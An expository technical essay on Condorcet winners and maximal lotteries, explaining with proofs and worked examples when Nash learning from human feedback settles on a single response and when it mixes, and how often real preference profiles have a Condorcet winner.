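# How often preferences have a Condorcet winner, and when maximal lotteries and Nash preference alignment settle on one option

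## Majority comparisons, maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a group should choose the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. This option is now called the Condorcet winner, and some groups don't have one. A maximal lottery is a randomized voting rule that gives all its probability to the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise spreads the probability over several options in proportions that depend on the majority votes.

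In 2023, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a method for training language models on human comparisons, brought maximal lotteries into machine learning. How often a Condorcet winner exists therefore matters outside elections too, because it determines how often a model trained this way would settle on a single answer to a prompt.

### One prompt, three responses, five annotators

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt "What is your favourite colour?" has three permitted responses: red, green and blue. Two of the five annotators rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each colour is an option, the general word for anything a group can choose, such as a candidate in an election or a response from a language model. The list of five rankings is the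 preference profile.

For each pair of colours, count the share of annotators who prefer the one in the row to the one in the column:

| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | – | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| **green** | 0/5 | – | 2/5 |
| **blue** | 3/5 | 3/5 | – |

The majority margin of one option over another is the share who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. The same profile gives these margins:

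| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 0 | +1 | −1/5 |
| **green** | −1 | 0 | −1/5 |
| **blue** | +1/5 | +1/5 | 0 |

A Condorcet winner is an option whose row is positive everywhere off the diagonal. Here, blue is the Condorcet winner and beats each rival by a thin margin. A weak Condorcet winner ties with at least one rival and loses to none, so its row has a zero somewhere off the diagonal and no negative entries. Ties cannot arise when an odd number of people all give strict rankings.

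Now let two of the three annotators who put blue first change their minds and rank green first, then blue, then red. Two annotators hold red–green–blue, one holds blue–red–green and two hold green–blue–red. The margins become:

| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 0 | +1/5 | −1/5 |
| **green** | −1/5 | 0 | +3/5 |
| **blue** | +1/5 | −3/5 | 0 |

Red beats green by three votes to two, green beats blue by four to one, and blue beats red by three to two. Every row contains a negative number, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give its symmetric form in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, with three equal groups and a two-thirds majority in each comparison.

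In a Condorcet cycle, each option beats the next by majority and the last beats the first. A cycle rules out a Condorcet winner only if it is at the top. A fourth colour that beat the other three would be the Condorcet winner even if those three formed a cycle. The top cycle, or Smith set, is the smallest set whose members each beat every option outside it. It contains only blue in the first profile and all three colours in the second. Maura-Rivero and colleagues imagine the top cycle for a request to summarize the French Revolution as a set of good summaries. A majority prefers each of these to any summary outside the set, but people disagree about the summaries within it.

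### Maximal lotteries

When no option beats all the others, one can ask whether some randomized choice does at least as well as every other randomized choice. A lottery is a probability distribution over the options. Its support is the set of options to which it gives positive probability, and a lottery with only one option in its support is deterministic. To compare lottery $p$ with lottery $q$, draw one option from each and look up the margin of the first over the second. The average over many such draws is the expected majority margin:

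$$p^{\top} M q = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y),$$

where $M$ is the table of margins. A maximal lottery is a lottery $p$ for which this number is at least zero against every $q$. In other words, no other lottery beats it.

The definition describes a game in which two players each name a colour in secret, and the second pays the first the margin of the first player's colour over her own (if the margin is negative, the first pays the second). The game is zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, since both choose from the same list under the same rules. In the second profile, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so an opponent can beat any fixed choice. A player does better to randomize, and a maximal lottery is an optimal way to do so.

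A maximal lottery always exists. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. It states that the largest average payoff $v$ the first player can guarantee by randomizing equals the smallest average payoff to which the second player can limit the first. The second player can therefore guarantee an average payoff of $-v$. Because the game is symmetric, the two players' best guarantees are equal, so $v = -v$ and $v = 0$. This means some lottery has an expected margin of at least zero against every lottery, which makes it maximal.

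In a cycle of three options, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the second profile, red gets 3/5 and green and blue get 1/5 each. Against a rival who always names green, the lottery's expected margin is 3/5 × 1/5 from red minus 1/5 × 3/5 from blue, which is zero. It is also zero against a rival who always names red or always names blue. Red has the largest share because only blue beats it, and blue is risky to name when green beats it so heavily. With three equal groups, the margins are equal and each colour gets one third.

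Germain Kreweras first considered these lotteries in 1965. Peter Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984 and studied them in more detail. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, add that the maximal lottery is unique in almost all profiles, and always unique when an odd number of voters give strict rankings. Linear programming finds it quickly.

Maximal lotteries are defined by majority margins alone, so they don't require full rankings. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a way to reach them through single comparisons. An urn holds balls, each labelled with the name of an option. A random voter draws two, says which she prefers, relabels the loser with the winner's name and puts both back. Occasionally, someone relabels a random ball with a random option, so that no option disappears permanently.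 Over many rounds in a large urn, the frequencies of the winning options approach a maximal lottery as the random relabelling becomes rare. Language-model developers collect similar data, one preference between two responses at a time.

### Training on human comparisons

The standard way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each response a single score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is a logistic function of the difference in their scores, $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. They then adjust the language model's policy, the probability distribution over responses that it gives for each prompt, to raise the average score. They subtract a penalty, of strength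 $\tau$, for moving the policy away from a reference policy, typically the model before this adjustment. This is called KL regularization because the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

Without the penalty, the best policy under RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest score, which need not be the Condorcet winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer the response to a randomly drawn alternative. In the first colour profile, with every pair compared equally often, red averages 70% against the other two colours, blue 60% and green 20%. The best policy would therefore always choose red, even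 though three in five annotators rank blue first.

Cycles are a harder obstacle for a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that models of this type impose transitivity on the feedback, whether or not the feedback is transitive. To reproduce the majorities of the second profile, red would have to score above green, green above blue, and blue above red. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, scores that agree with every majority exist if and only if the profile has no Condorcet cycle.

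Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dispense with the score. They fit a preference model that takes two responses at once and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$ given the prompt. From this they define a preference between policies. Draw a prompt, draw one response to it from policy $\pi$ and one from policy $\pi'$, and let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a random person prefers the response from $\pi$. The NLHF objective is

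$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The objective selects the policy $\pi^*$ that has the best result against its strongest rival. It defines a game in which two players each choose a policy. When both choose $\pi^*$, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone.

### Subtracting one half

The payoffs in this game are probabilities, which add up to one across the two players, whereas the payoffs in the colour game were margins, which add up to zero. The difference is only one of scale. If everyone states a preference, the share preferring $y'$ to $y$ is one minus the share preferring $y$ to $y'$, so

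$$M_x(y,y') = P(y \succ y' \mid x) - P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 2\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The same equation holds on average for responses drawn from two policies. Subtracting one half from every payoff and doubling the result does not change how strategies compare, so a policy that solves the NLHF game for a prompt also solves the margin game for that prompt and is therefore a maximal lottery over the responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the identity this way and extend it to annotators who are indifferent between two responses by counting half of the indifferent share for each side, as would happen on average if those annotators picked at random.

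The full objective averages over many prompts. If the policy is unconstrained, so that its distribution for one prompt can vary without affecting any other, the game splits into a separate margin game for each prompt. This is because the strongest rival gives the strongest reply to each prompt, and the best policy uses the best distribution for each prompt. Each game has finitely many options if responses have a maximum length. A real neural network is not unconstrained in this way, since adjusting its parameters for one prompt also changes its responses to others. The identity also requires $\tau = 0$. With KL regularization the game has a unique equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, but the penalty makes that equilibrium depend on the reference policy.

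Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried the colour example on a small language model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 2,048 simulated comparisons for each profile. On the five-annotator profile with a Condorcet winner, RLHF drove the probability of red close to one, while a self-play method from the NLHF family did the same for blue. When three equal groups formed a cycle, the self-play method gave each colour about a third of the time, and RLHF settled on a single arbitrary colour. The experiment used only three one-word answers and read preferences directly off the data, so it shows that the algorithm can find the lottery in a tiny game but gives no evidence about open-ended text.

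The two methods differ near a perfectly balanced cycle, as an example from Munos and colleagues shows. Three types of people each care about one pair of responses and are indifferent on the other two pairs. The first type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. The first type makes up $1/3 - \epsilon$ of the population and each of the others $1/3 + \epsilon/2$. The equilibrium gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ each and $y_3$ a probability of $1/3 - \epsilon$, so a slight change in the population shifts it only slightly. But the highest-scoring response jumps from $y_2$ to $y_1$ as $\epsilon$ goes from just below zero to just above it.

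Munos and colleagues take this as a sign that NLHF fits diverse preferences better, but the smoothness depends on the cycle. With only two options, a maximal lottery is majority rule, so a response that 51% of people prefer gets probability one even though 49% prefer the other.

### One response or several

Whether NLHF keeps some variety in a model's answers therefore depends on the preference profile for each prompt. Barring ties, the unregularized solution puts all its probability on one response exactly when the prompt has a Condorcet winner, and otherwise spreads it over several. The relevant comparisons are response-level, between individual answers to one prompt. Model-level comparisons, between whole models over many prompts, can have a clear winner even if most of the individual prompts have none. So the question is how often, across the prompts that people actually write, some response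 beats every other possible response by majority.

Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case a maximal lottery would seldom randomize. Liu and colleagues, however, prove that for a fixed number of three or more annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows. This holds under impartial culture, which assumes that every voter draws a ranking independently and uniformly at random, and under a family of less even distributions.

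## When a maximal lottery puts all its probability on one option

Condorcet winners matter for language models because the NLHF equilibrium is a single response exactly when one exists. Liu and colleagues prove this for the unregularized game with finitely many responses and no ties. They also prove that when there is a Condorcet winner, the only equilibrium is for both players to always give that response.

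### Proof of the equivalence

Let $M(u,v)$ be the majority margin of option $u$ over option $v$. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every single option is at least zero, because its margin against another lottery is an average of its margins against the options in that lottery's support.

Let $w$ be a Condorcet winner. A player who always names $w$ earns $M(w,v) > 0$ against any other option $v$, and zero against $w$ itself. She never earns less than zero, so the lottery that gives $w$ probability one is maximal.

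No other lottery is. If $p$ gives $w$ a probability below one, a rival who always names $w$ earns

$$\sum_{v \neq w} p(v)\,M(w,v)$$

on average. Every margin in this sum is positive and so is at least one of the probabilities, so the rival comes out ahead and $p$ is not maximal.

For the converse, suppose that the lottery that always picks some option $w$ is maximal. Then $M(w,v) \geq 0$ for every $v$, since otherwise some option would beat $w$ and the lottery would not be maximal. If there are no ties, $M(w,v) > 0$ for every $v \neq w$, so $w$ is the Condorcet winner. Only this last step uses the assumption of no ties.

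An NLHF equilibrium is a pair of policies, which might differ. Each player can win half of the comparisons by copying the other, so at an equilibrium each wins exactly half. Neither player can do better by switching policies, so no policy beats either one in more than half of comparisons. Each policy is therefore a maximal lottery, and the proof above applies to both.

Liu and colleagues credit Duersch and colleagues with a similar result from 2012: a symmetric zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, unless every option loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues add that this equilibrium is unique. In social choice theory, a rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one is called Condorcet-consistent, and Brandl and colleagues count this property among the main attractions of maximal lotteries.

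The theorem applies to any finite list of responses, including a sample from a model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) solves the game over such samples. In 73.8% of its 64-response samples, the response with the best average result also beat every other response, so the equilibrium put all its probability on that response.

A large minority may dislike the winner, as in the earlier case of 51% against 49%. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 600 of 900 voters rank one option first and the other 300 rank it last. The maximal lottery gives that option probability one, while random dictatorship, which picks a random voter's favourite, gives it two thirds. A maximal lottery randomizes only if majorities conflict with one another or there is a tie, not merely because voters disagree.

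### Ties and weak winners

A weak Condorcet winner has a payoff of at least zero against every option, so the lottery that always picks it is still maximal, but it may not be the only maximal lottery. If there are only two options and the voters split evenly, every lottery is maximal, including both deterministic ones. More generally, any mixture of weak Condorcet winners is maximal.

An option can receive probability in a maximal lottery without being a weak winner. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, give an example with three voters. One ranks $a$ first, then $b$, then $c$; another ranks $c$ first, then $a$, then $b$; and the third ranks $b$ first and is indifferent between $a$ and $c$. So $a$ beats $b$ by one vote, $b$ beats $c$ by one vote, and $a$ and $c$ tie. Only $a$ is a weak winner, yet every lottery that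 gives $a$ at least one half and $c$ the rest is maximal. This is because only $b$ beats $c$, and against such a lottery $b$ loses to $a$ at least as often as it beats $c$.

When voters give strict rankings, an odd number of voters guarantees a unique maximal lottery. A profile with several maximal lotteries must therefore have an even number of voters, and adding one voter with any ranking leaves exactly one maximal lottery, as Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. Most familiar voting rules, including Borda's, lack this property.

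Ties between a language model's responses may have a more ordinary source, since two responses can differ by only a comma and annotators may not care which they get. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries satisfy composition-consistency, a property that is relevant to such near-copies. If every voter ranks a set of variants next to each other, so that any option outside the set compares the same way with all of them, then the set's total probability doesn't depend on how many variants it contains. The lottery divides that total as it would if the variants were the only options.

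If a summary has three phrasings that each beat every rival summary but form a cycle among themselves, there is no Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery mixes the three phrasings. A reader who asked the question repeatedly would still get what looks like the same answer. Whether the equilibrium is deterministic can therefore depend on how finely one distinguishes responses.

### A cycle below the top

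Liu and colleagues give a numerical example of a Condorcet winner above a cycle, with four responses. Each entry below is the share of people who prefer the response in the row to the one in the column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| **2** | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| **3** | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| **4** | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

Response 1 beats response 2, which beats response 3, which beats response 1. Response 4 beats all three, so the equilibrium puts all its probability on response 4. Without it, the equilibrium would give responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, by the formula for three-option cycles derived below. Adding a response that is only slightly better than the rest ends the randomization, even though preferences among the first three are unchanged.

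A profile without ties that has no Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. Every response in it loses to some other response, so we can start at any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one. Because the list is finite, we eventually return to a response we have already visited, which completes a cycle. A cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner.

Any cycle contains a cycle of three. In a longer cycle, comparing two responses that are two steps apart gives a shorter cycle whichever of them wins, and repeating this eventually leaves three responses. Checking every triple is therefore enough to tell whether a reward model could agree with every majority, but not whether NLHF would mix responses. A data set could contain many cyclic triples and still have a Condorcet winner for every prompt, so the number of cyclic triples is poor evidence about how often the equilibrium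 is deterministic.

When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the response with the highest score is preferred to each of the others more than half the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and NLHF both put all probability on that response.

### Which options a mixed lottery uses

When a maximal lottery does mix, it mixes only over the top cycle.

To see why, suppose that a lottery $p$ gives some probability to options outside the top cycle. If it gives all its probability to such options, any member of the top cycle beats it. Otherwise, let $q$ be the lottery obtained by redrawing from $p$ until an option from the top cycle comes up. We then compare $q$ with $p$. When the draw from $p$ lies in the top cycle, both draws follow the same distribution, so the average margin is zero. When it lies outside, the draw from $q$ beats it. The overall average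 is positive, so $p$ loses to $q$ and is not maximal.

An option outside the top cycle can have many supporters. If 40% of annotators rank a response first and 60% rank it last, it loses to every other response, and the equilibrium gives it no probability.

Without ties, a mixed maximal lottery needs at least three options. If it used only two, one would beat the other, and a rival who always chose the stronger one would break even when the lottery picked that option and gain when it picked the weaker one. With ties, a maximal lottery can mix just two options even when there is no weak winner. Suppose $a$ and $b$ tie, $a$ beats $d$ but loses to $c$, and $b$ beats $c$ but loses to $d$, with every win by the same margin. Choosing $a$ or $b$ with equal probability then breaks even against all four options.

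For an odd number of voters with strict rankings, the number of options in the support is always odd. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker attribute this to Laffond and colleagues, who proved it in 1997. One proof starts from a standard fact about symmetric zero-sum games, which *Nash without Numbers* (2026) also uses: every option in the support breaks exactly even against the lottery. This is because the lottery's average margin against itself is zero, and that average has no negative terms, so it can't have positive ones either. For every option $v$ in the support,

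$$\sum_{u} p(u)\,M(u,v) = 0.$$

With an odd number of voters, the support has an odd number of options. The margin between any two different options, counted in votes, is then an odd whole number. Suppose the support had an even number $k$ of options. Replacing each odd entry in its margin table with 1 doesn't change whether the determinant is odd, and the resulting table, with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, has determinant $(-1)^{k-1}(k-1)$, which is odd. The original determinant would therefore be odd, and so not zero, which would make $p = 0$ the only solution of the equations. But $p = 0$ is not a lottery, so $k$ can't be even. In simulations by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, the support usually has one or three options.

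A top cycle of exactly three options always has all three in the support, but a larger one may leave some out. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two thirds of people favour the winner in every comparison. Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, so all four are in the top cycle. Response 2 also beats 4, and 3 also beats 1. The unique equilibrium gives one third each to responses 1, 2 and 3 and nothing to response 4, which beats 1 but loses to 2 and 3, for an average margin of −1/9 against that mixture.

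Liu and colleagues also consider the case where majority preferences are random. With many responses, the top cycle then almost always contains all of them, which they take as a sign that NLHF could preserve preferences for each one. Their own example is a reason for caution, because a response must be in the top cycle to get positive probability, but being there doesn't guarantee it.

### Three options in a cycle

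The break-even condition yields the rule for three-option cycles used earlier. Let $a$ beat $b$ by a margin of $x$, $b$ beat $c$ by $y$, and $c$ beat $a$ by $z$, all positive. There are no ties and no winner, so all three options are in the support, and the lottery must break even against each of them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{against } a:&\quad z\,p_c - x\,p_b = 0,\\
\text{against } b:&\quad x\,p_a - y\,p_c = 0,\\
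\text{against } c:&\quad y\,p_b - z\,p_a = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The equation for $b$ gives $p_a/p_c = y/x$ and the equation for $a$ gives $p_b/p_c = z/x$. Since the probabilities add up to one,

$$p_a = \frac{y}{x+y+z},\qquad p_b = \frac{z}{x+y+z},\qquad p_c = \frac{x}{x+y+z}.$$

In the earlier cycle of five annotators, the margins are 1, 3 and 1 votes, so the maximal lottery gives red probability 3/5, green 1/5 and blue 1/5.

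The formula becomes simpler when the cycle comes from three groups with rotated rankings. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Condorcet paradox this way and notes that the interesting case is when every group is smaller than half. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of people rank the options $a$–$b$–$c$, a share $\beta$ rank them $b$–$c$–$a$ and a share $\gamma$ rank them $c$–$a$–$b$. The margins are $x = 1-2\beta$, $y = 1-2\gamma$ and $z = 1-2\alpha$, which add up to one. In that case, $a$ gets probability $1-2\gamma$, $b$ gets $1-2\alpha$ and $c$ gets $1-2\beta$. If one group is larger than half, its favourite is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability.

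An option's probability depends on the size of the group whose favourite beats it, not directly on the size of the group that ranks it first. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give a profile of 100 voters in which 48 rank the options $a$–$b$–$c$, 3 rank them $b$–$c$–$a$ and 49 rank them $c$–$a$–$b$. The maximal lottery gives $c$ a probability of 0.94, $b$ 0.04 and $a$ 0.02. The favourite of 48 voters therefore has only a 2% chance of being chosen, although Liu and colleagues describe a mixed equilibrium as one that preserves minority preferences.

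### The jump at a tie

In this case, $x$ and $y$ stay fixed while $z$, the margin of $c$ over $a$, shrinks to zero and changes sign. In the table, $x$ and $y$ are 10 percentage points each.

| Margin of $c$ over $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| +2 points | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| +0.2 points | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 0 | 50% to 100% | 0% | the rest |
| −0.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% |

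As $c$'s margin over $a$ approaches zero, so does the probability of $b$, and the lottery approaches one that gives $a$ probability $y/(x+y)$ and $c$ the rest. Once $a$ beats $c$, $a$ is the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to one. When they tie, the limiting lottery, the lottery that always picks $a$, and every mixture of the two are maximal. Brandl and colleagues' continuity condition requires only that a limit of maximal lotteries be maximal, so maximal lotteries satisfy it despite the jump.

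A change in one person's ranking can be enough to make a maximal lottery put all its probability on one option. In the cycle of five annotators, blue beats red by three votes to two. If the annotator who ranks blue first swaps blue and red, red beats both other colours and its probability rises from 3/5 to 1.

The leading option can change as well. If the three voters who rank $b$ first in the profile of 100 voters swap their bottom two options, $a$ beats $c$ by 51 votes to 49. It still beats $b$ by 97 to 3, so it is the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery, which gave $c$ a probability of 0.94, now puts all its probability on $a$.

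This jump makes little difference to the NLHF objective. When $c$ beats $a$ by 0.2 points, a policy that always gives $a$ loses to its strongest rival by only 0.2 points. It is therefore almost as good as the equilibrium, even though the equilibrium divides its answers nearly evenly between two options. A training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could end near either policy. When the true margin is this close to zero, errors in estimating a single pair can also determine whether the computed equilibrium is deterministic.

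### Who wins, and by how much

Some definitions of maximal lotteries use only the winner of each pair and ignore the size of the majority. Kreweras's original proposal did this by replacing each positive margin with 1 and each negative margin with −1, then solving the same game. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) explains the difference by comparing options drawn from two lotteries. The version that uses only winners compares the lotteries by how often a majority prefers one draw to the other, while the version that uses margins compares them by how many voters do so on average. Social choice theorists call these C1 and C2 maximal lotteries, respectively. NLHF corresponds to the C2 version, since its payoffs are the shares of people who prefer each response.

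The two versions agree when there is a Condorcet winner. The proof of the equivalence used only the signs of the winner's margins, so it still holds when every margin is replaced by 1 or −1. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker study a family of versions that each apply an increasing function to the margins, and all of them give the Condorcet winner probability one.

The C1 and C2 lotteries can differ widely in a cycle. In a three-option cycle with margins of 1, 3 and 1, the C1 lottery gives each option a probability of 1/3, while the C2 lottery gives probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Cubing the margins first would give 27/29, 1/29 and 1/29. With more options, the C1 and C2 lotteries may put their probability on entirely different options, though Brandl, Brandt and Stricker found only a handful of such cases among millions of simulated profiles.

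Frank and Lederer note that C1 lotteries are known for their robustness to small changes in preferences. Changing a margin has no effect unless it changes which option wins the pair. But the lottery can jump at a tie. In a three-option cycle, it goes from one third on each option to a single option as soon as one majority reverses. C1 lotteries also ignore the size of each majority, which most people would want a rule to use. In the profile of 100 voters, the C1 version gives $b$ a probability of one third even though 97 voters prefer $a$ to it.

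Brandl, Brandt and Stricker add a more general objection. They construct a profile with five voters and nine options in which the majorities are so symmetrical that the C1 version has to give each option a probability of one ninth. Every voter ranks each of three particular options directly below one of three others. Moving the probability of the lower three to the higher three gives a lottery that all five voters prefer. They prove that only the C2 version always avoids choosing a lottery when every voter prefers another.

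The choice between the versions does not affect how often the result is deterministic. If there are no ties, knowing which response won each pair is enough to tell whether the equilibrium for a prompt is a single response, even without the size of any majority.

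## The case that a Condorcet winner usually exists

Theorists who study real ballots seldom find an election without a Condorcet winner. In a primer on Condorcet voting for the University of Chicago, Foley and Maskin (2025) write that "in actual elections, a Condorcet winner almost always exists," and they expect this especially in partisan contests. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker agree. Their simulations draw preferences at random, and they regard the amount of randomization in them as an upper bound on what real voters would produce. Brandt (2018) calls impartial culture unrealistic in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, but even under that assumption, a Condorcet winner exists among four options at least 82% of the time.

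This work is about elections, but if annotators' preferences over responses resemble voters' preferences over candidates, the unregularized NLHF equilibrium is a single response for nearly every prompt. Annotators would also have little reason to misreport. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that when there is a Condorcet winner, no voter can misreport her ranking and get a lottery that is more likely to pick something she prefers to that winner than something she likes less.

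Whether the resemblance holds depends on why elections have Condorcet winners. One explanation is that the options lie on a line, such as the left-right political spectrum. Another is that people judge the options by a common standard of quality.

### Options on a line

Suppose five summaries of an article differ only in length: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. Each of five readers has a different favourite and likes summaries less the further they get from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black studied such preferences, called single-peaked, in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in one order, called the axis, so that every voter prefers $y$ to $z$ whenever $y$ lies between her favourite and $z$. A voter may rank options on opposite sides of her favourite either way, so the reader who likes 200 words best can prefer 100 to 400 or the reverse.

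The 200-word summary, the median reader's favourite, is the Condorcet winner. Readers whose favourites are 50, 100 and 200 words prefer it to any longer summary, which would be further from their favourite length. Readers whose favourites are 200, 400 and 800 words prefer it to any shorter one for the same reason. It therefore gets at least three of the five votes in every comparison. The same argument works for any odd number of voters. Because the 200-word summary is the Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability one, although only one reader in five ranks it first.

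With an even number of voters, there are two middle voters. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) shows that the weak Condorcet winners are each one's favourite option and every option between those two on the axis.

Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles among the options below the Condorcet winner. Of any three options, no voter ranks last the one that lies between the other two on the axis. Suppose that $b$ lies between $a$ and $c$, and that $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter prefers both $c$ to $a$ and $a$ to $b$. That voter ranks $b$ last, which single-peaked preferences don't allow. A cycle in the other direction is impossible for the same reason.

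Single-peakedness is a strong assumption. For a given axis, only $2^{m-1}$ of the possible rankings of $m$ options are single-peaked. With three options, that is four of the six rankings. With five it is 16 of 120, and with ten it is about one in 7,000.

### Weaker conditions

Another structure that guarantees a winner puts the voters in order instead of the options. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for every pair of options, everyone who prefers one option stands to the same side of everyone who prefers the other. Readers might line up by expertise, for example, if the more expert of two readers always leans towards the more technical of two answers. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's whole ranking then matches the majority's, because on any pair she agrees with the voter at one end of the line and everyone between them, and together they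 form a majority.

Preferences are group-separable when the options can be split repeatedly into two blocks, with each reader preferring everything in one block to everything in the other. Suppose the first split is between lists and prose. If most readers prefer prose, every prose response beats every list. The prose responses might then split into formal and informal ones, and so on until single responses remain. With an odd number of readers, every split has a majority, and following it each time leads to a response that beats all the others.

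A Condorcet winner can exist even when preferences do not fit on a single line. Suppose a plain answer $o$ has three elaborations: $a$ adds jokes, $b$ adds equations and $c$ adds history. One reader ranks them $a$–$o$–$b$–$c$, another $b$–$o$–$c$–$a$ and the third $c$–$o$–$a$–$b$. The elaborations form a cycle, but the plain answer beats each of them by two votes to one. These preferences are single-peaked on a tree, with $o$ at the centre and a branch for each elaboration. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* explains that moving from a line to a tree keeps the Condorcet winner but allows cycles below it, which do not affect the equilibrium. But joining the ends of the line to make a circle can remove the winner.

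### A shared scale of quality

People don't need to agree on a line if they largely agree on quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner, and the same is true whenever the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ has the form

$$P(y \succ y') = F\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),$$

where $F$ is any increasing function with $F(0)=1/2$. Unless another response ties for the highest score, the top response has a positive score difference from every rival, so more than half of people prefer it.

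Individuals can still disagree a good deal. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.4 means that about 60% prefer the better response and 40% the worse one. A developer who believes the model describes annotators for a given prompt therefore accepts that the prompt has a Condorcet winner, unless responses tie for the highest score.

The assumption that a Condorcet winner exists is most plausible for factual and technical prompts. When someone asks why a program crashes, readers mostly want a correct diagnosis and a working fix. A reader who prefers the worse answer has probably missed an error. If most readers judge each pair correctly, the majority comparisons follow the true order of quality. A winner may still exist when most readers make the same mistake. A confident wrong answer could beat every other response, and the equilibrium would then be that single bad response.

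Correctness alone rarely picks out one response, though, because there may be hundreds of ways to explain the same working fix. Readers who share a standard of correctness rank all of these above responses with broken fixes, which keeps the broken ones out of the top cycle. They then choose among the working ones by length, tone and layout, so there is a Condorcet winner only if their tastes in these also have some structure.

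### Two issues instead of one

Suppose responses differ both in length and in how technical they are, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Three readers each have an ideal combination and prefer whichever response is closer to it. The table gives the squared distances from their ideals to three responses:

| | A: (0, 0) | B: (4, 0) | C: (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader 1, ideal (1, 0)** | 1 | 9 | 17 |
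| **Reader 2, ideal (4, 2)** | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| **Reader 3, ideal (1, 3)** | 10 | 18 | 2 |

Readers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner, although each reader's preferences on either issue alone are single-peaked.

A compromise response at (1, 2), the median ideal length and median ideal technicality, beats A, B and C. But readers 2 and 3 would prefer a response at (1.5, 2.5) to this compromise. Readers 1 and 3 would prefer (1, 2.5) to (1.5, 2.5), and readers 1 and 2 would prefer (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), which completes another cycle.

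If every combination of length and technicality is available, there is no Condorcet winner. For any response off the straight line between two readers' ideals, there is another response nearer the line that is closer to both ideals, and two of the three readers are a majority. A winner would therefore have to be on all three such lines, but they are the sides of a triangle and have no point in common.

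Charles Plott found the general condition in 1967. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates it for a finite number of voters with smooth preferences, at most one of whom has her ideal at the point being tested. No small change can defeat that point if and only if the other voters can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. The paper extends the result to continuous populations, where the share of voters who want to move in any cone of directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite cone. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar expect such a balance to be rare.

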